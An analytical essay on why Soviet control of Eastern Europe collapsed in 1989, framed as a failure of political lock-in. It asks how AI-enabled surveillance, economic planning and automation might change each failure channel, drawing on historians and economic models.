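# The 1989 collapse of the Soviet bloc as a failure of lock-in, and what AI-enabled control might change

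## The Soviet bloc, its collapse in 1989 and the idea of lock-in

The Soviet bloc was the group of communist states in Central and Eastern Europe that the Soviet Union dominated from the late 1940s until 1989. The six discussed here are Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Each had its own government and army, but none could abandon communist rule without Soviet consent. Between June and December 1989 the communist parties of all six lost their hold on power, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later.

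A sphere of influence is a set of formally independent states whose political systems a stronger state can decide or veto. The Soviet sphere was a long and determined attempt to keep one political order in place across several countries, and because many of its archives have since opened, historians can study much of it from the inside. This makes it useful evidence for assessing the claim, made by some writers on artificial intelligence (AI), that a government could use AI to hold power for an extremely long time. AI-enabled control here means using AI for surveillance, censorship, persuasion, administration or force to keep a regime in power. Soviet leaders had to rely on people for all five, and their control of the bloc failed in 1989. Whether AI would have preserved it depends on what exactly failed.

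### How control was layered

Control ran through four layers, with the leadership in Moscow at the top. It kept troops in most of the six countries and tied their economies together through the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance from 1949 and their armies through the Warsaw Pact from 1955, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel's *A special historical analysis* (2024) recounts. Kramer (2025) argues in *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* that the Pact, formally a defensive alliance against NATO, served mainly to police its own members. The military planning fits that view. The allied armies, except Romania's from the mid-1960s, trained mostly for an offensive to the west, so they never developed the means to resist an invasion from the east. Soviet marshals and generals ran the joint command, and a secret statute of March 1980, which only Romania declined to accept, would have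 put the allied forces directly under Soviet control in wartime.

Client governments, which depended on Moscow for their survival, ruled the bloc's countries day to day. The state owned almost every enterprise, so citizens' jobs and living standards depended on their attitude to the regime. From the 1970s the client governments had a real say in the Warsaw Pact's diplomacy, though much less in its military affairs.

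The third layer consisted of the enforcers who had to carry out any repression, namely police, soldiers, militia, border guards and secret police. Border guards had authority to shoot anyone who tried to leave illegally. The bottom layer was the population, which lived under surveillance, could not choose its rulers and for the most part could not leave.

In an ordinary year, Moscow had little to do at the top layer of control. A Polish policeman obeyed a Polish officer, who answered to a Polish minister. People at every level expected that anyone who seriously challenged the local party would sooner or later face the Soviet army. This expectation made the bloc fairly cheap to control, but it also meant that if Moscow changed its mind about using the army, it could unsettle six other governments at once.

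### Repairs by force, 1953 to 1981

There was reason to expect Soviet intervention. In June 1953 Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany. In the autumn of 1956 the Soviet army crushed a revolution in Hungary without allied troops, although the Romanian, Bulgarian and Czechoslovak authorities were willing to send some. In August 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia, where the communist leader Alexander Dubček had begun reforms that included an end to censorship. Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian units took part because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted the operation to look multilateral.

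After the invasion of 1968, Moscow claimed a right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger, which Western commentators called the Brezhnev Doctrine. Sergei Kovalev set it out that September in a *Pravda* article, which Michigan State University's *Brezhnev Doctrine* summarises, and Brezhnev took up the theme before a Polish party congress on 12 November. According to the extract in *The Warsaw Treaty Organisation* (2011), he began by professing "strict respect for the sovereignty of all countries". But under the doctrine, a communist party could choose its own path only if the choice harmed neither socialism at home nor the other socialist countries, and Moscow decided what counted as harm. If socialism weakened in one country, the other socialist states "cannot look indifferently upon this", in the wording Kramer quotes.

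Its hardest case was Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity emerged in the summer of 1980. Kemp-Welch's *Poland and the Brezhnev Doctrine (1968-1989)* describes sixteen months of hesitation as Soviet leaders weighed an invasion. They mobilised troops, staged exercises in and around the country and pressed the Polish leadership to act, until General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981 using only Polish forces.

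Moscow used its own army to suppress opposition in 1956 and led a coalition in 1968. In 1981 a client government used its own forces, while the Soviet army served as the threat. These few cases are weak evidence of a trend, but the 1981 method required far less of Moscow. It worked only because the client government and its enforcers did as Moscow wished.

### The events of 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and began to reform the Soviet system. In Poland, strikes in the summer of 1988 led Jaruzelski's government to negotiate with Solidarity, which it had outlawed. Their agreement of April 1989 reserved 65 percent of the lower house, the Sejm, for the ruling party and its allies, and opened the remaining seats and all 100 seats of a new Senate to free election. The sequence below begins with that election. Most of the dates come from the Wilson Center's *EotCW Chronology*.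 The dates for the removals of Erich Honecker in East Germany and Todor Zhivkov in Bulgaria come from Bruegel, which puts both one day later than the Wilson Center does. Indiana University Libraries' *revolutions 1989 chronology* agrees with Bruegel on Zhivkov.

| Country | Opening event | The party loses its hold |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 4 June: first round of the elections; after the run-off of 18 June Solidarity has all 161 Sejm seats open to it and 99 of 100 in the Senate | 24 August: Tadeusz Mazowiecki becomes the first non-communist prime minister since the early postwar years |
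| Hungary | 16 June: ceremonial reburial of Imre Nagy, a leader of the 1956 revolution | 19 September: government and opposition agree on multiparty elections for 1990; 7 October: the ruling party dissolves itself and re-forms as a socialist party |
| East Germany | 2–9 October: mass marches in Leipzig | 18 October: Egon Krenz replaces Honecker; 9 November: the Berlin Wall opens; 1 December: parliament abolishes the party's special status |
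| Bulgaria | 3 November: about 9,000 people demonstrate in Sofia | 10 November: Petar Mladenov replaces Zhivkov, party leader since 1954; 11 December: Mladenov pledges free elections |
| Czechoslovakia | 17 November: riot police confront a march in Prague | 24 November: the party leadership resigns; 29 November: parliament strikes the party's "leading role" from the constitution; 29 December: the dissident Václav Havel becomes president |
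| Romania | 17 December: security forces fire on demonstrators in Timișoara | 22 December: Nicolae Ceaușescu flees Bucharest; 25 December: execution of Ceaușescu and his wife after a hasty trial |

Poland went from its first vote to Mazowiecki's appointment in eleven weeks. In Czechoslovakia the party lost its constitutional monopoly on power twelve days after the march in Prague, and in Romania Ceaușescu fell five days after the shooting in Timișoara. Romania was the only one of the six countries where the collapse was violent, with hundreds dead. The Warsaw Pact lasted about a year and a half longer than the governments it had protected, disbanding on 1 July 1991.

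### Lock-in, and whether the bloc ever had it

Few people foresaw the collapse. Kramer writes that nearly all the Cold War specialists on the Warsaw Pact took it for granted that the alliance would be a permanent fixture in Europe. In April 1985 its leaders, including Gorbachev, had renewed the treaty for another thirty years. Either the specialists had mistaken a fragile order for a permanent one, or the order was close to permanent and something unusual happened to it. Deciding between these explanations requires a more strictly defined term than "permanent".

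Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" to mean a state of affairs in which an order has become so hard to change that it is likely to last for a very long time. How long is partly convention. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, refers to centuries, millennia or longer. Definitions also differ in scope. One by the physicist Jess Riedel, which *what is lock in* compares with others, starts from a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. The Soviet case needs a narrower concept, within-sphere lock-in, which is the lock-in of one political order inside a single sphere, whatever happens outside it.

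Lock-in limited to one country or bloc is a coherent idea, but it is not easy to achieve. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay on how decisions in this century might shape the far future, says that one country could use advanced AI to lock in its own institutions without ruling the world. For this to last indefinitely, the essay adds, the country would have to become the global hegemon later or keep a stable share of global power. A locked-in sphere would therefore have to withstand continuing pressure from rivals, foreign markets and foreign broadcasts.

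The essay prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which lock-in occurs when the range of long-run outcomes with any real chance becomes much smaller. Defining lock-in as an order that nobody can leave would miss the cases Forethought considers central, in which the people in power could change the order at any time but never do. The preferred definition rightly takes the rulers' own future choices into account. If a ruler can dissolve an order by changing his mind, it is locked in only if something makes it very unlikely that he or his successors will do so.

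Lock-in differs from both longevity and control that survives only while nobody tests it. It concerns an order's odds of lasting, and the bloc's forty years do not show that its odds were good, since an order with poor odds can last that long by luck. The bloc's control was also seriously tested, in 1953, 1956, 1968 and 1980–81, and survived each time. But because those crises all tested whether a society could break away while Moscow was determined to hold it, they provided very little evidence about whether the client governments could survive once Moscow was no longer determined to do so.

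The bloc was arguably still on its way to lock-in. Soviet leaders used the crises to tighten their control. After 1956 they signed agreements that let their "temporary" garrisons stay in four countries indefinitely and charged the hosts for much of the cost. They added Czechoslovakia after invading it in 1968. The Brezhnev Doctrine set stricter rules than before. This resembles what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for twenty more, then for forty, until their hold on power is indefinite.

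An order that breaks down every decade or so could last as long as one that never does, provided someone is certain to repair it, so the Soviet bloc's repeated crises do not by themselves show that it wasn't locked in. But nobody was certain to repair the bloc. A few men in Moscow decided on each intervention afresh, no mechanism bound them or their successors to intervene, and they had hesitated over Poland for well over a year. The treaty of 1985 could extend the alliance to 2015 on paper, but it could not ensure that Soviet leaders would be willing to enforce it. A more orthodox leader than Gorbachev might well have kept the bloc going for longer, perhaps for decades, but that would still fall well short of lock-in.

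### Failure channels, and what AI could do to them

A failure channel is a distinct way in which control over a sphere can break down. Explanations of 1989 point to five of them:

- Economic stagnation: the order produces too little to pay for its own upkeep and to keep its subjects and clients compliant.
- Refusal at the centre: the dominant power has the means to rescue a client government and decides against using them.
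- Unreliable enforcers: the people who receive the order to repress do not carry it out.
- News from outside: people learn that life is better elsewhere, or that protesters next door have won, and act on it.
- Hidden discontent: people conceal what they think, so rulers cannot tell how much opposition they face until it is in the street.

Accounts of 1989 tend to merge the questions of why the regimes were weak, why they fell when they did, and why they fell with so little bloodshed. Kramer, in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, insists on separating the first two. He argues that popular opposition had been intense for decades and was no deeper in 1989 than in the earlier crises, but Soviet policy had changed. He does not think this change was enough by itself. Moscow kept its decision against intervention secret, so the crowds still had to overcome their fear of Soviet tanks, and hard-line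 leaders had to lose their nerve. Chance also helped, especially in the opening of the Berlin Wall.

The same caution applies to economic explanations. According to Bruegel, growth in the communist countries had been slowing since the mid-1960s and had given way to stagnation or decline by the 1980s. Such a slow decline can explain why a regime was weak, but it doesn't easily explain why the regime fell in November 1989.

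Individual cases give further reason to treat these questions separately. The Polish regime was weak in 1981 but did not fall. Ceaușescu's regime in Romania fell within weeks of its neighbours, but with much more bloodshed. Protesters were also killed elsewhere in 1989. In April Soviet troops killed at least twenty people at a demonstration in Tbilisi, in Soviet Georgia, and on the day of the first Polish vote the Chinese army killed hundreds of protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The low level of bloodshed in most of the bloc therefore needs its own explanation, and a technology that made regimes richer or better informed would not necessarily affect it.

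AI-enabled control could affect any one channel in four ways, which a small shop can illustrate. AI closes a channel if it removes the weakness, as a shop ends thefts from the till when it stops taking cash. It narrows a channel if it makes failure less likely, as security cameras reduce shoplifting but don't eliminate it. It moves a channel if the weakness reappears elsewhere. For example, an owner who replaces the door key with a code no longer has to worry about a lost key, but does have to worry about everyone who knows the code. AI leaves a channel open if it does not affect the weakness, just as none of these changes to the shop would fix a leaking roof.

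In a sphere of influence, it also matters who controls the AI system. A client government that can watch and police its population without help needs its patron less, so the same system could make the client more secure while weakening the patron's control over it. The verdict "moved" is the easiest to miss, because anyone who looks only at the old weak spot will find it gone and conclude that AI has closed the channel. Asking in each case which people or systems must now keep working for the control to hold helps prevent this mistake.

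## Economic stagnation and whether AI would remove it

The economic explanation of 1989 is that the communist governments fell because they could no longer provide the rising consumption they had promised, and so lost the public's acquiescence. Their planned economies had stopped catching up with the West, and when growth no longer paid for the promised consumption, the governments borrowed from Western banks. By the late 1980s several of them could barely service the loans, and the Soviet Union, whose oil income had fallen, could no longer afford to help. There is good evidence of slow growth, debt and costly Soviet support, but it is harder to show that these explain why six governments fell in half a year.

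### Growth, Western loans and Soviet oil

The table below uses figures from *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe* (Crane 1988), a RAND study that compiles official growth rates and the best-known estimates of Soviet trade subsidies, by the economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous. Communist statisticians measured net material product, which leaves out most services, and tended to overstate growth, so the rates are a better guide to trends than to levels. The 1981–85 column shows the average of the annual rates, and the subsidy column shows the total of the annual estimates.

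| Country | Growth per year, 1971–75 (%) | 1976–80 (%) | 1981–85 (%) | Estimated Soviet trade subsidy, 1970–84 (billions of 1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 7.8 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| Czechoslovakia | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 26.4 |
| East Germany | 5.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 35.1 |
| Hungary | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 12.7 |
| Poland | 9.8 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 22.8 |
| Romania | 11.2 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

Growth slowed across the bloc after 1975, but only Poland had a real slump, with output falling 12 percent in 1981 and another 5.5 percent in 1982. Debt hurt the other countries more than their growth rates suggest. In 1982 East German output officially grew by 2.6 percent, but the amount left for use at home fell by 3.4 percent because the country had to export more than it imported to pay its creditors. The government absorbed most of the loss by cutting investment, which fell by a fifth that year.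 This protected consumption for the time being but made later growth less likely.

In *The Logic of 1989*, Savranskaya puts the socialist countries' combined debt to the West at $163.9 billion in 1986. By 1989 Poland owed about $40 billion and Hungary about $20 billion, though Hungary's debt per person was nearly twice Poland's.

In May 1989 East Germany's planning commission told the party's inner leadership that the country's Western debt was growing by 500 million Deutschmarks a month and that it would be insolvent by 1991. On 30 October, twelve days after Honecker's fall, the planning chief Gerhard Schürer and four other officials put a bleaker paper before the Politburo. *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlussfolgerungen* (Schürer, Beil and colleagues, 1989) warned that merely stopping the debt from growing in 1990 would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 percent, which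 would make the country ungovernable. People later often quoted a debt of 40 billion Deutschmarks (more than $20 billion), but researchers using East German files and West German central bank data arrived at 19.9 billion (about $10.8 billion). Much of the difference seems to have been foreign currency held in reserve by a secretive trading organisation run by Alexander Schalck, one of Schürer's co-authors.

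East Germany was in serious trouble, but not as close to bankruptcy as its Politburo believed. The false figure may well have weakened the leaders' resolve in their last weeks, but it could not have caused the marches in Leipzig, which had already begun.

The Soviet subsidy came mostly through prices. The Soviet Union sold its allies oil for less than it would have fetched elsewhere and paid generously for machinery that few Western buyers wanted. Marrese and Vaňous tried to measure the subsidy by estimating the ruble's dollar value separately for six groups of goods. Suppose a ruble of fuel is worth $2 on the world market and a ruble of machinery 50 cents. If Moscow exchanges a billion rubles of fuel for a billion rubles of machinery, the trade balances in rubles, but Moscow has given up $2 billion of goods for $0.5 billion, a subsidy of $1.5 billion.

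By this method, the subsidy came to well over $100 billion between 1970 and 1984, peaking at $15.6 billion in 1981. Several economists thought this too high, mainly because the estimate depends on an assumption about how poor East European machinery was. Raimund Dietz pointed out that at these exchange rates, the Soviet Union's terms of trade would have improved much more with Eastern Europe than with the West. That is implausible, because energy prices had risen and energy made up a larger share of Soviet exports to the West. Others argued that members of any closed trading bloc charge one another prices that differ from world prices, so some of the apparent generosity was a by-product of the arrangement. Crane treats the estimates as a firm upper bound.

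The subsidy was also income that Moscow gave up by not selling elsewhere, and it may not have felt like a gift to East Europeans. By the mid-1980s they were shipping almost 50 percent more goods for the same quantity of Soviet imports than in 1975. According to a CIA analysis, Moscow used the oil price rises of the 1970s to extract more and more resources from the region, but it never took full advantage of its position, and it let its allies run deficits and pay with shoddy goods. Even so, *Making Sense of the Soviet Trade Shock in Eastern Europe* attributes the whole fall in Hungarian output after 1990 to the collapse of Soviet trade, including the end of subsidised imports.

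### From asset to liability

*The empire strikes back* (Bunce, 1985) explains why the Soviet Union ended up paying its dependencies. It was published in the year Gorbachev took office, so hindsight did not shape its argument. In Bunce's account, an ideal empire would strengthen Moscow's security, enrich its economy and stabilize its domestic politics. Under Stalin the bloc came close to this. In the first postwar years it transferred roughly as much capital to the Soviet Union as the United States gave Western Europe through the Marshall Plan. By the end of the Brezhnev era, in 1982, the bloc served only Soviet security, and at a higher cost than before.

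Her explanation is that Moscow had concentrated control too well. In each client state the party ran both the government and the economy, so any complaint about wages or meat was also a complaint about the party. From the mid-1950s these parties felt pressure to keep up rapid growth and raise consumption. Because they relied on Moscow for fuel, markets and their hold on power, they passed this pressure on to Moscow. In the late 1960s Soviet and East European leaders turned to Western trade and credit for relief. Western banks, which held large deposits from oil exporters, lent readily. But the command economies' goods sold poorly in the West, two world recessions made matters worse, and the client states ended the 1970s more dependent on both the West and Moscow.

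Soviet leaders eventually reached a similar view. Savranskaya reports that at a Politburo session in March 1988, Gorbachev said foreign assistance was taking 41 billion rubles a year from the budget, and his prime minister said the world price of oil had fallen from 180 to 54 rubles a ton. That October an adviser, Georgy Shakhnazarov, warned that Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and East Germany might go bankrupt at the same time. Historians disagree about how much such pressure determined what Gorbachev did.

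Bunce explains well why the bloc became expensive, but not why Soviet leaders would give it up, since great powers often pay a lot for security they value.

### How a stable command economy can collapse

Soviet output per head rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987 and was still growing slowly in 1989. Then real incomes fell by a third in four years. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, asks how an economy could be stable for so long and fail so abruptly. Aslund (2000), in *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism*, disputes this picture, arguing that the Soviet economy was in far worse shape than most people understood and that part of the later fall in output was only apparent. But even if the economy was weaker than Harrison describes, weakness alone need not have made it collapse suddenly.

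Harrison models the economy as a game between a dictator and a producer, who stands for everyone from factory workers to industrial ministers. The dictator moves first and decides whether to monitor output, at a cost *m*. If he doesn't, the producer steals an amount *s*. The producer then chooses whether to work hard, which costs her *e* and adds *f* to output. To get her to work hard, the dictator promises a reward *r* for high output and a punishment *p* for low output. If he punishes her, he loses *q*, the difference between what a skilled manager produces at her desk and what she produces in a labour camp.

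The worker works hard if the reward exceeds her effort minus the punishment she avoids (*r* > *e* − *p*). But once she has done the work, the dictator gains by keeping the reward for himself. If the game is played only once, she knows this and doesn't work hard. Repeating the game can solve the problem, because a dictator who cheats today gets no effort tomorrow. Once monitoring costs more than it saves in theft, he will keep his word and keep monitoring only if *r* < δ(*f* + *s* − *m*), where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to next year's income relative to this year's. High output is stable as long as some reward fits between these two limits. As monitoring becomes more expensive, the upper limit falls until no reward fits.

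The regime can fail earlier if producers stop believing that anyone will punish them. They then ignore the threat *p*, and they have another reason to strike, because a strike might end monitoring and let them steal. They will now work only for a reward above *e* + δₚ*s*, where δₚ is the weight they give to the future. The most the dictator can afford to offer also falls, to *f* + *s* − *m* − *q*(1/δ − 1), because he must first pay to make punishment believable again.

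As an invented example, let *f* be 10, *e* 6, *p* 4, *s* 2, *q* 9 and *m* 7, with a δ of 0.9 for the dictator and 0.5 for the producer. In normal times, any reward between 2 and 4.5 keeps the system going. Once fear has gone, producers want at least 7 but the dictator can offer at most 4, so he gives in. Only a belief has changed; costs and technology are the same as before. In this range, the command system is profitable to run but impossible to defend if anybody challenges it, so it survives on the dictator's reputation for brutality.

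Harrison thinks the Soviet Union had drifted into that range. As workers became better educated, punishing them became more wasteful and satisfying them became harder. More varied products and a growing service sector made output harder to count. Gorbachev relaxed the pressure, and in the summer of 1989 workers struck for higher pay and received concessions where earlier leaders would have sent troops. Others saw that they could win concessions by striking too.

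Nobody can observe most of these costs, which weakens Harrison's account. As a sign that monitoring took ever more labour, he relies on the share of adults in the Communist Party, which rose from under 1 percent in the early 1920s to 9 percent in the late 1980s, but this is suggestive at best. The Hoover Institution has published a rival account in which the leadership did the damage itself. Gorbachev's enterprise law of June 1987 stripped the industrial ministries of their power, and in September 1988 he closed the party departments that supervised industry, with nothing to replace either. Both decisions came before the strikes. In both accounts the system could not run without coercion, but they differ on whether its ruler was forced to withdraw that coercion or did so by mistake. AI that made supervision cheaper would help a ruler in Harrison's account, whereas in the rival account he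 would need better advice and the judgment to follow it.

### Testing the explanation against 1989

In Harrison's chronology, the Soviet economic collapse came too late to explain the fall of the bloc. Soviet output started to collapse in 1990, when all six client governments had already lost their hold on power. Economic decline could still have contributed through expectations, or through Moscow's growing reluctance to pay.

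Poland's experience also suggests that hardship did not bring governments down directly. The Polish government survived 1981 and 1982, when output shrank by a sixth. By 1985 the economy was growing again, officially at 3.4 percent, yet the party lost power four years later. East Germany reported steady growth and received the most generous Soviet subsidy, but its government fell too, while several poorer communist states outside Europe survived.

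Romania is the best test because it lacked several of the conditions the explanation relies on. It received very little Soviet subsidy, so it had little to lose when Moscow grew poorer. It also had almost no Western debt by 1989, because Ceaușescu had decided in the early 1980s to repay the roughly $10 billion the country owed. He did so by exporting food and fuel while Romanians queued for rationed bread and sat in unheated flats. He announced in the spring of 1989 that the debt had been repaid, and he was overthrown and executed that December.

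Romania shows that a regime could fall without unpayable debt or the loss of Soviet money. The economy could still have contributed, since Romanians had excellent economic reasons to hate their government. If Ceaușescu had spent the $10 billion on heating instead of repaying debt, fewer people might have protested.

Stagnation gave people a grievance, left governments with less to placate them with, and made any rescue more expensive. It had done so for at least a decade before 1989 without bringing down any of these governments.

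### Could AI make central planning work?

In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in *The Computer and the Market* that electronic computers had made the market an outdated way of solving economic equations. Soviet planners were short of computing power. Harrison quotes a systems analyst of the 1960s who predicted that at the current rate the entire adult population would be working in planning by 1980. Computers without AI have since removed much of that obstacle.

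In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek had already identified a more stubborn problem. A planner needs facts that only people on the spot possess, and they cannot always put them into words. AI is a more serious answer to this than Lange's computers were, because it can draw on messages, drawings, camera footage and machine logs that no planning office could have read. It is harder to find out what people would give up to get something, since they reveal this mainly when they have to choose. Planners in the bloc got round this by basing prices for trade between their countries on past world prices, which capitalist markets had set. A sphere planned with AI could do the same as long as markets kept running elsewhere.

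Soviet enterprises also lied to planners. They hid capacity, padded their requests and hoarded labour, and planners could check only a fraction of it. An AI system that compared a factory's reported output with its electricity use, freight and deliveries would catch a great deal. But the worst falsehoods often came from higher officials. Romania reported growth of 7.7 percent for 1985, the highest in the bloc, while its people went cold, and East Germany's Politburo received a badly wrong figure for the country's debt. A system that gets its data from such officials will repeat their errors, and one that can overrule them will help only if the ruler wants to know what it finds.

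Better information would still leave the problem of incentives. A Soviet manager who beat his target got a higher one the next year, so he took care not to beat it by much. AI might help by estimating what a factory could produce without waiting for its manager to reveal it. It would not stop the state from rescuing failing enterprises, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai considered a basic defect of these economies. Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to avoid losses, and no ruling party wants to close a town's only employer. Easing the pressure on managers did not work either. When Soviet planners set easier targets in 1976 to encourage efficiency, output growth fell and efficiency did not improve, according to the Hoover Institution account.

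AI could make the most difference to innovation. The planned economies were poor at it because a new product disrupted the current year's plan and rewarded nobody. A state that can direct AI systems to do research no longer depends on its managers for ideas, though it still depends on them to retool their factories.

In Harrison's terms, all this is mostly a fall in *m*, the cost of monitoring. If *m* in the example above falls from 7 to 3 and nothing else changes, the dictator can pay a reward of up to 8 after a strike. The producers want 7, so the system survives the challenge that destroyed it before. On this model, AI could make a command economy considerably more stable without making it more inventive or its citizens happier. This result depends on monitoring being the binding cost, which Harrison inferred but could not measure.

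A regime can last without planning its economy. China's rulers kept the party and let in markets, and they could add AI to that arrangement with far less trouble than using it to plan. This makes a richer and more durable dictatorship more likely. But any bloc that did plan would still face the problem Bunce described. If one system sets every wage and price, everyone knows whom to blame for a shortage, and a client government that runs on its patron's AI will pass the complaint on to the patron, as Soviet client governments once did over oil.

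AI would therefore make collapse through economic stagnation less likely, but still possible. It would directly ease the difficulties of computation, information and supervision, but would do much less about a ruler who rescues failing firms, believes false figures or, like Ceaușescu, imposes hardship on his people to pursue a goal of his own.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

A regime could also escape the economic constraint by no longer needing its people's work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the "resource curse" of oil states. A government that lives off taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their objections, while one that lives off oil has much less reason to do so. If AI comes to do most of the work, they argue, every state and large company will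 face the incentives of an oil state. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea beyond the economy and argue that people could lose power without a coup or an AI rebellion. In their account, states, markets and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed humans to take part in them. As AI takes over those roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens in all three at once, and people who have lost economic power find it harder to defend their political power.

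The history of the bloc gives this argument some support. Solidarity had power because Poland could not run without shipyards and mines. Polish governments withdrew food price increases after strikes in 1970–71 and again in 1976. In Harrison's game, the producer has leverage only because *f*, the value of her effort, is large. If *f* is close to zero, a strike does the dictator no harm, so he can ignore her instead of rewarding her.

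Romania, on the other hand, shows that a ruler's dependence on workers may offer them little protection. Ceaușescu needed Romanian workers as much as any ruler needed his, and he let them freeze. Workers can use that dependence only if they can act together, and Romanians mostly could not until December 1989. How much power citizens would lose to automation depends on how much their labour gave them, which in the harsher dictatorships may have been less than Drago and Laine's argument implies.

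Oil states are also an uncertain guide. Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, and remained one. Iran's monarchy had enormous oil revenues but fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes dictatorships last longer. Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist the curse, and think that people who act early enough can avoid it. That is less reassuring for a sphere like the Soviet one, which had no such institutions.

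The Iranian strike points to a difficulty with partial automation. When machines do most of the work, the people who do the rest become more important. A regime that has automated its factories but needs engineers to maintain its data centres has replaced ten million workers who each had little leverage with a few thousand who each have a lot. The ruler has far fewer people to fear and can pay them well and watch them closely, as the Soviet Union did with its nuclear scientists, but they could stop everything within a day.

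Full automation would remove even that group, so strikes and lost taxes would no longer threaten the government, but it would not make people content. A ruler who could no longer control citizens through their jobs, as the bloc's governments had, would have to use handouts instead. Handouts might give the ruler more control, because people who live on state payments have no other income when the payments stop. They might also leave millions of people with nothing to do and the state as the obvious target of their resentment, and those people could still gather in mass protests.

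Automation would change both the costs and the benefits that Bunce attributes to a dominant power's control of its clients. Supporting client governments would cost little for a state whose machines produced most of what they needed. The clients would also be worth less to it, since their workers and industries would add little to what it already had, leaving territory, minerals and security as their remaining value. Client governments would no longer have to bargain with their own workforces, but they would depend on whoever supplied the chips, software and electricity that kept the machines running. If that supplier were the patron, it could bring down a client government by cutting off the supply.

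## Moscow's decision not to use force

The Soviet Union still had the means to rescue its client governments in 1989 and chose not to use them. Its leaders made that decision privately over several months and kept it from those governments. Slow growth and costly subsidies gave them reasons to want a cheaper bloc, but earlier Soviet leaders had sent in tanks despite considerable expense. The important questions for lock-in are why these leaders decided differently and whether anything could have held them to their predecessors' policy.

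### A leader who meant to strengthen the bloc

When Gorbachev took office, he did not intend to let the bloc go. On 6 March 1985, five days before he became leader, he told the bloc's ideology secretaries that every official should show "constant readiness to defend socialist gains". This was the language of the Brezhnev Doctrine. Kramer, who found the speech in the Soviet archives, traces the same attitude through 1986. Some East European officials wanted to renew the Warsaw Pact for only five or ten years, but Gorbachev insisted on thirty. In June 1986 he reminded the Politburo with some pride that no socialist country had ever gone back to the old order. Soon afterwards, in Warsaw, he defended Poland's 1981 martial law.

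Gorbachev later remembered this differently. He claimed to have told the East European leaders in March 1985, when they came to Moscow for his predecessor's funeral, that the Soviet Union would no longer rescue them. Savranskaya largely accepts his account and dates the real change in policy to his first months in power. She relies partly on Anatoly Chernyaev, later Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, who recalled him announcing that "kindergarten was over" and that he would not interfere even if the allies asked him to.

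But Chernyaev did not become an adviser until 1986, and according to Kramer the transcripts of the meeting, which Russia declassified in December 2010, contradict the story. Gorbachev did compare the allies to kindergarten children in a speech to Soviet diplomats in May 1986, so Chernyaev may have dated a real remark a year too early. Gorbachev also said in that speech that any allied initiative Moscow had not approved was bound to fail.

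Savranskaya has better evidence that Gorbachev disliked bullying the allies. In June 1985 Oleg Rakhmanin, a senior party official who dealt with the bloc, published an article in *Pravda* under a false name, attacking "national models" of socialism. Gorbachev was furious and rebuked Rakhmanin's superiors. Yet when people in Bratislava asked him about the 1968 invasion in April 1987, he said that Moscow and Prague had come "to the right conclusions then". Savranskaya attributes his caution on that trip to pressure from the Czechoslovak leaders, one of whom had warned that reopening the subject could be catastrophic for the country.

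The record for these years is still incomplete. Nichols (2005), in *Who Gave You the Right to Mock a Great Power*, described 1985 to 1988 as "something of a black box" in Kramer's earlier articles and would have started the account in 1987. A party meeting that January revealed how far conservatives had stalled reform. Later that year, a young German landed a plane in Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an opportunity to shake up the military.

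The implications for lock-in depend on when Gorbachev became willing to let the bloc go. If he was already willing when he took office, the Politburo chose the wrong man. If he changed his mind in office, it could have chosen a man loyal to the bloc and still lost it. The documents suggest that he changed his mind in office, at least judging by what he told other people.

### How the policy changed in 1988

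Gorbachev had expected better discipline and new managers to revive the economy without much political change. By 1988 this had failed, and he decided that recovery required political reform and lower military spending. He had also replaced enough senior officials to act on that view. Because relations with the United States had improved, particularly after the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he no longer assumed that NATO would exploit any loosening of Soviet control.

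Soviet specialists were meanwhile giving Gorbachev a different account of the bloc's troubles. In June 1988 Shakhnazarov sent him a paper from an academic institute that blamed the "hegemonic aspirations" of earlier Soviet leaders. Gorbachev marked up the covering note, and in a speech to a party conference later that month he echoed the paper, calling the imposition of a social system from outside a dangerous relic of the past. That autumn he abolished the party department that had supervised relations with the bloc's ruling parties and merged its work into another department, which left fewer officials whose job was to interfere in those countries.

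In a memorandum of 6 October 1988, Shakhnazarov warned the Politburo of bankruptcies and told it that all the socialist countries showed the same symptoms because they had the same disease, the economic and political model that the Soviet Union had given them. A crisis might therefore hit all of them at once. He wanted the leadership to rule out ending such crises by military means, but he also warned that if one came, the Soviet Union would have to rescue its allies, with enormous material, political and even human losses. To avoid this contradiction, he pressed for reform before a crisis arrived.

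Kramer calls the danger the "Khrushchev Dilemma", after the Soviet leader who faced the Hungarian revolution in 1956. If a violent uprising broke out and Gorbachev sent troops, he would wreck his reforms at home and his relations with the West. If he did nothing, his opponents would accuse him of betrayal and try to remove him. His reforms also made an uprising more likely by weakening the fear of Soviet tanks that had kept people quiet. Gorbachev believed that political accommodation would help hold the bloc together (Gati 2013).

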